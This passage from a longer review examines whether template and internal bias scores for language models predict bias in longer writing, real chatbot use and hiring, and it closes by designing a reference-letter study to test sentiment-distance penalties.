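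In the same experiments, one bias score improved as behaviour got worse. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B to 3 bits improved its score on a stereotype test scored like CrowS-Pairs from 73.4% to 66.7%. But its bias score on BBQ questions that gave too little information to answer rose from 3.8 to 13.0, where 0 is ideal. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that compression had made the models less certain about both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, which brought the preference closer to even. A penalty that makes a model worse at using the group word could improve a fairness score for a similar reason.

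### From internal measures to applications

Many researchers have tried to predict an application's bias from the representations inside a model. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, used hundreds of models to test whether this works. They measured bias in word embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures, for example, whether male words are closer to career words and female words closer to family words. They made the embeddings more or less biased in steps, then used each version to build a system that detects hate speech or resolves pronouns.

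The internal measure was not a good guide to the systems' bias, because the two did not consistently rise and fall together across tasks, languages and types of embedding. The clearest positive correlation was in English pronoun resolution, but it appeared with only one of the two types of embedding. Gender bias in Spanish hate-speech detection showed no positive correlation with the measure under any conditions.

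Part of the problem was that the measures used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matching word lists and found moderate to high correlations for pronoun resolution, but little or none for hate speech. Even when the embeddings had a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system's performance differed by about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation in an earlier study disappeared when the internal measure came from a different dataset ($r^2 = 0.025$). The concern remains with newer models. The literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that an internal bias score can change while an application's behaviour stays the same.

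This evidence applies more to Huang and colleagues' penalties, which reduce an internal measure, than to their fairness scores, which come from text the model writes. A fall in the Wasserstein distance is therefore better evidence of how the model will behave in an application than a fall in the cosine distance, but the Wasserstein distance is still measured using short templates.

### From short tests to longer writing

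*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether short tests predict bias in longer writing. It used seven models trained to follow instructions, three from Meta's Llama-2 family and four from Google's Flan-PaLM family. It studied how the models associate occupations with men or women, not sentiment bias.

Two of the three short tests gave the model an opening such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female next words. In the third, the model had to identify whom the pronoun referred to in 3,160 sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". A biased model would be more confident of the right answer when the physician was "he" rather than "she".

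For the longer writing, Lum and colleagues had Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM models write about people in 40 occupations. The tasks were bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, descriptions of imaginary product users, and short passages for people learning English. Each Llama-2 model wrote 30 texts per task and occupation, and each Flan-PaLM model wrote 64. Lum and colleagues then counted pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman.

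They calculated three scores. For occupation $o$, let $p_o^m$ and $p_o^f$ be the shares of texts about men and women, and let $p_o^s$ and $p_o^a$ be the shares that match and contradict the stereotype. With $O$ occupations,

$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o |p_o^m - p_o^f|, \quad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p_o^m - p_o^f), \quad \text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p_o^s - p_o^a)$$

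The ideal value for all three scores is 0, but the same texts can do well on one score and badly on another. If a model always makes nurses women and chief executives men, and follows the same pattern for equal numbers of other female- and male-majority jobs, its skew is 0 but its other two scores are 1. Each short test has a matching score that uses probabilities instead of shares.

Of the three Llama-2 models, the 13-billion-parameter version scored as the least biased on all three short tests. In the longer writing, it scored best in only two of the nine combinations of score and task: neutrality in the language exercises and skew in the bedtime stories. A model picked at random would have scored best in three of the nine on average. The Flan-PaLM results were similar.

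The models' bias rankings also differed across the three writing tasks. The least biased model for bedtime stories wasn't reliably the least biased for user descriptions, so no single test could have identified the best model for both. Even with a better short test, evaluators would still need to test each task directly.

But the study is small. The nine Llama-2 combinations all involve the same three models and the same choice of winner, so they are far from nine independent tests. With seven models, even a correlation of 0.7 between two measures would not be statistically significant. The results are enough to reject the assumption that a short test reliably picks the best model, but they can't rule out a moderate relationship. Lum and colleagues also wrote the prompts for the longer tasks instead of taking them from real users.

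Results on sentiment might carry over to real use better than results on the gender of characters, because tone can affect a whole text. They might also carry over worse, because instruction-tuned models write so many cheerful stories. Bouchard's rankings are the closest evidence on sentiment, and they are no more encouraging.

### Real chats and hiring

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) come much closer to real use in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. At OpenAI, they had access to millions of ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so they took the first message of a conversation and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. They then used a language model to judge whether the difference between two responses reinforced a harmful stereotype. To account for chance variation, they subtracted the rate of differences that went against the stereotype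 from the rate of those that supported it.

The rate for gender was below 0.1% on average across a random sample of English prompts, but it varied widely between tasks. When users asked for a story, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy or clarity between genders or races.

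They also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and their measure of bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. This is encouraging evidence that training can reduce bias on real prompts, but they measured stereotypes rather than sentiment, and the training was very different from Huang and colleagues' penalties. Results on real prompts can also depend on wording. When one user asked for five projects for "ECE", which can refer to education or engineering, the mix of answers depended on the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference disappeared.

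The names in the study belong to the people using the chatbot, while those in Huang and colleagues' templates belong to the people the text is about. A chatbot could give Jamal the same help as Jake but still write less warmly about Jamal when his manager asks for a reference. The judge's ratings also matched human ratings less closely for race than for gender, so the low rates for racial stereotypes are less certain. Other researchers can't reproduce the exact results because the chats are private, but they could apply the method to public collections of conversations.

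Hiring is a harder case because a model's answer can affect who gets a job. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) report a significant gap between how well bias-reduction methods perform in existing tests and in realistic settings. They recommend changing a model's internal representations instead of relying only on instructions in the prompt. Huang and colleagues' penalties also act on internal representations, but that is not evidence that they would work in hiring, where the outcome is a decision rather than the tone of a text.

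Huang and colleagues did not put their penalised models into an application, and neither did the later researchers who borrowed their templates or fairness scores, such as DeepMind's Gopher team, Bouchard, and Berrayana and colleagues. The effect of the two penalties on a working product is therefore unknown.

### Harm to people

There is one theoretical reason to expect a smaller sentiment distance to reduce harm. Suppose a text with sentiment score $s$ gives the person it describes a probability $f(s)$ of a good outcome, such as a job interview. Suppose also that $f$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of sentiment. Turning one group's scores into the other's requires an average move of $W_1$, so the difference in outcomes can't exceed

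$$\left|\mathbb{E}[f(S_A)] - \mathbb{E}[f(S_B)]\right| \le L \, W_1$$

For example, if the chance of an interview rises steadily by 50 percentage points from the most negative text to the most positive, $L$ is 0.5. A distance of 0.13, as between GPT-2's baker and accountant texts, could then lead to a difference of up to 6.5 points in the chance of an interview. A distance of 0.02, about the average for occupations in Huang and colleagues' news model, could lead to a difference of at most one point, and halving that distance would lower the limit to half a point.

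The limit holds only if the distance is computed from the texts people actually read, and if tone is the only thing about those texts that matters. A reader may also respond to the facts in a letter, or to a stereotype that sounds like praise. If an employer rejects every letter below some score, a tiny difference in tone can change the outcome, so $L$ has no useful upper limit.

None of the studies of real chats, longer writing or template scores measured $L$. Lum and colleagues suggest that bedtime stories could influence what jobs children think are open to them, which is plausible, but they did not study children. Eloundou and colleagues say that they can't determine the real-world effects of the differences they found. They also point out that many subtle differences could reinforce stereotypes even if no single user notices them. A user who gets a slightly cooler letter may not notice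 because they have no other version to compare it with.

Researchers can measure outcomes, though. Eloundou and colleagues describe a 2004 field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications. Applications with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Employers reacted to the names themselves, so equalising the tone of a model's letters wouldn't remove that bias, which could easily be larger than any effect of tone.

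The penalties could also make people worse off, because they made texts less relevant to their prompts. An accountant would probably prefer a slightly less positive reference that describes their work to one that is as positive as other people's but off topic.

### Simple tests as cheap warnings

Template tests are still worth running because they take little effort and anyone can repeat them after each change to a model. If the sentiment distance between two names triples after an update, the model's behavior has changed, even if the original score didn't predict how the model behaves in real use. Templates can also expose a problem that users would take a long time to report, since each user sees only one version of a text.

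How useful a warning is depends on how often it is right. Suppose 20% of applications have a harmful gap, and a template test flags 60% of those and 15% of the rest. A flag then raises the probability of a harmful gap from 20% to 50%, which is a good reason to look more closely. A pass lowers it only to about 11%, so a good score doesn't prove that a company's product is fair.

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for sentiment. If the test flagged harmful and harmless applications equally often, a flag would carry no information about harm. Lum and colleagues' results are a reason to take that possibility seriously. It is sensible to test an application directly if its template score is high, or if it affects people's prospects, whatever its score.

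### A study that would settle the matter

A good study would take models trained with the penalty and measure how they affect a real decision. Reference letters would suit such a study because their tone matters and employers act on them. Lum and colleagues name a 2023 study of generated reference letters as one of the closest to realistic use.

The researchers could start with one open-weight model and train 24 penalised versions, using each of the two penalties at four strengths, with three random starting points for each combination. They would give six more versions the same extra training without a penalty, to separate the penalty's effect from the training's. They would leave half the names out of the penalty's training data. They would then train every version to write letters from the same examples, and would also compress each one to 8 and 4 bits.

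At each stage, they would measure the sentiment distance on templates and on letters written from real managers' notes with only the name and pronouns changed. Swapping between names with similar associations would show how much the letters vary for reasons unrelated to race or gender. People would rate a sample of letters for warmth and accuracy without seeing the names. Thirty versions would give about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the template distance and the letter distance. Repeating the study with other base models would show whether the result generalizes.

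Before comparing the penalties' effects on hiring, the researchers should check whether tone affects recruiters' decisions. They could write a warm and a cool version of each letter with the same facts, and show each recruiter one version. If warmth raised the interview rate from 25% to 35%, about 330 decisions on each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. The experiment would also give a first estimate of $L$.

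The full comparison would need far more data. Suppose that about 30% of candidates get an interview, that letters from the unpenalised model produce a gap of 5 percentage points between groups, and that a penalty halves the gap. Detecting that improvement with 80% probability would take about 10,500 decisions for each combination of group and model, or 42,000 in all. The researchers could reduce this number by having each recruiter judge many letters, but the experiment would still be large. They could skip the full comparison if the first test found that even a big change in warmth made no difference.

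The penalties would be worth using if the gap in interviews shrank and the letters stayed accurate. If the distance fell on templates but not in the letters, developers would need to train and test on text closer to the application. If it fell in both but the gap in interviews remained the same, tone would be the wrong thing to equalise, at least for hiring.
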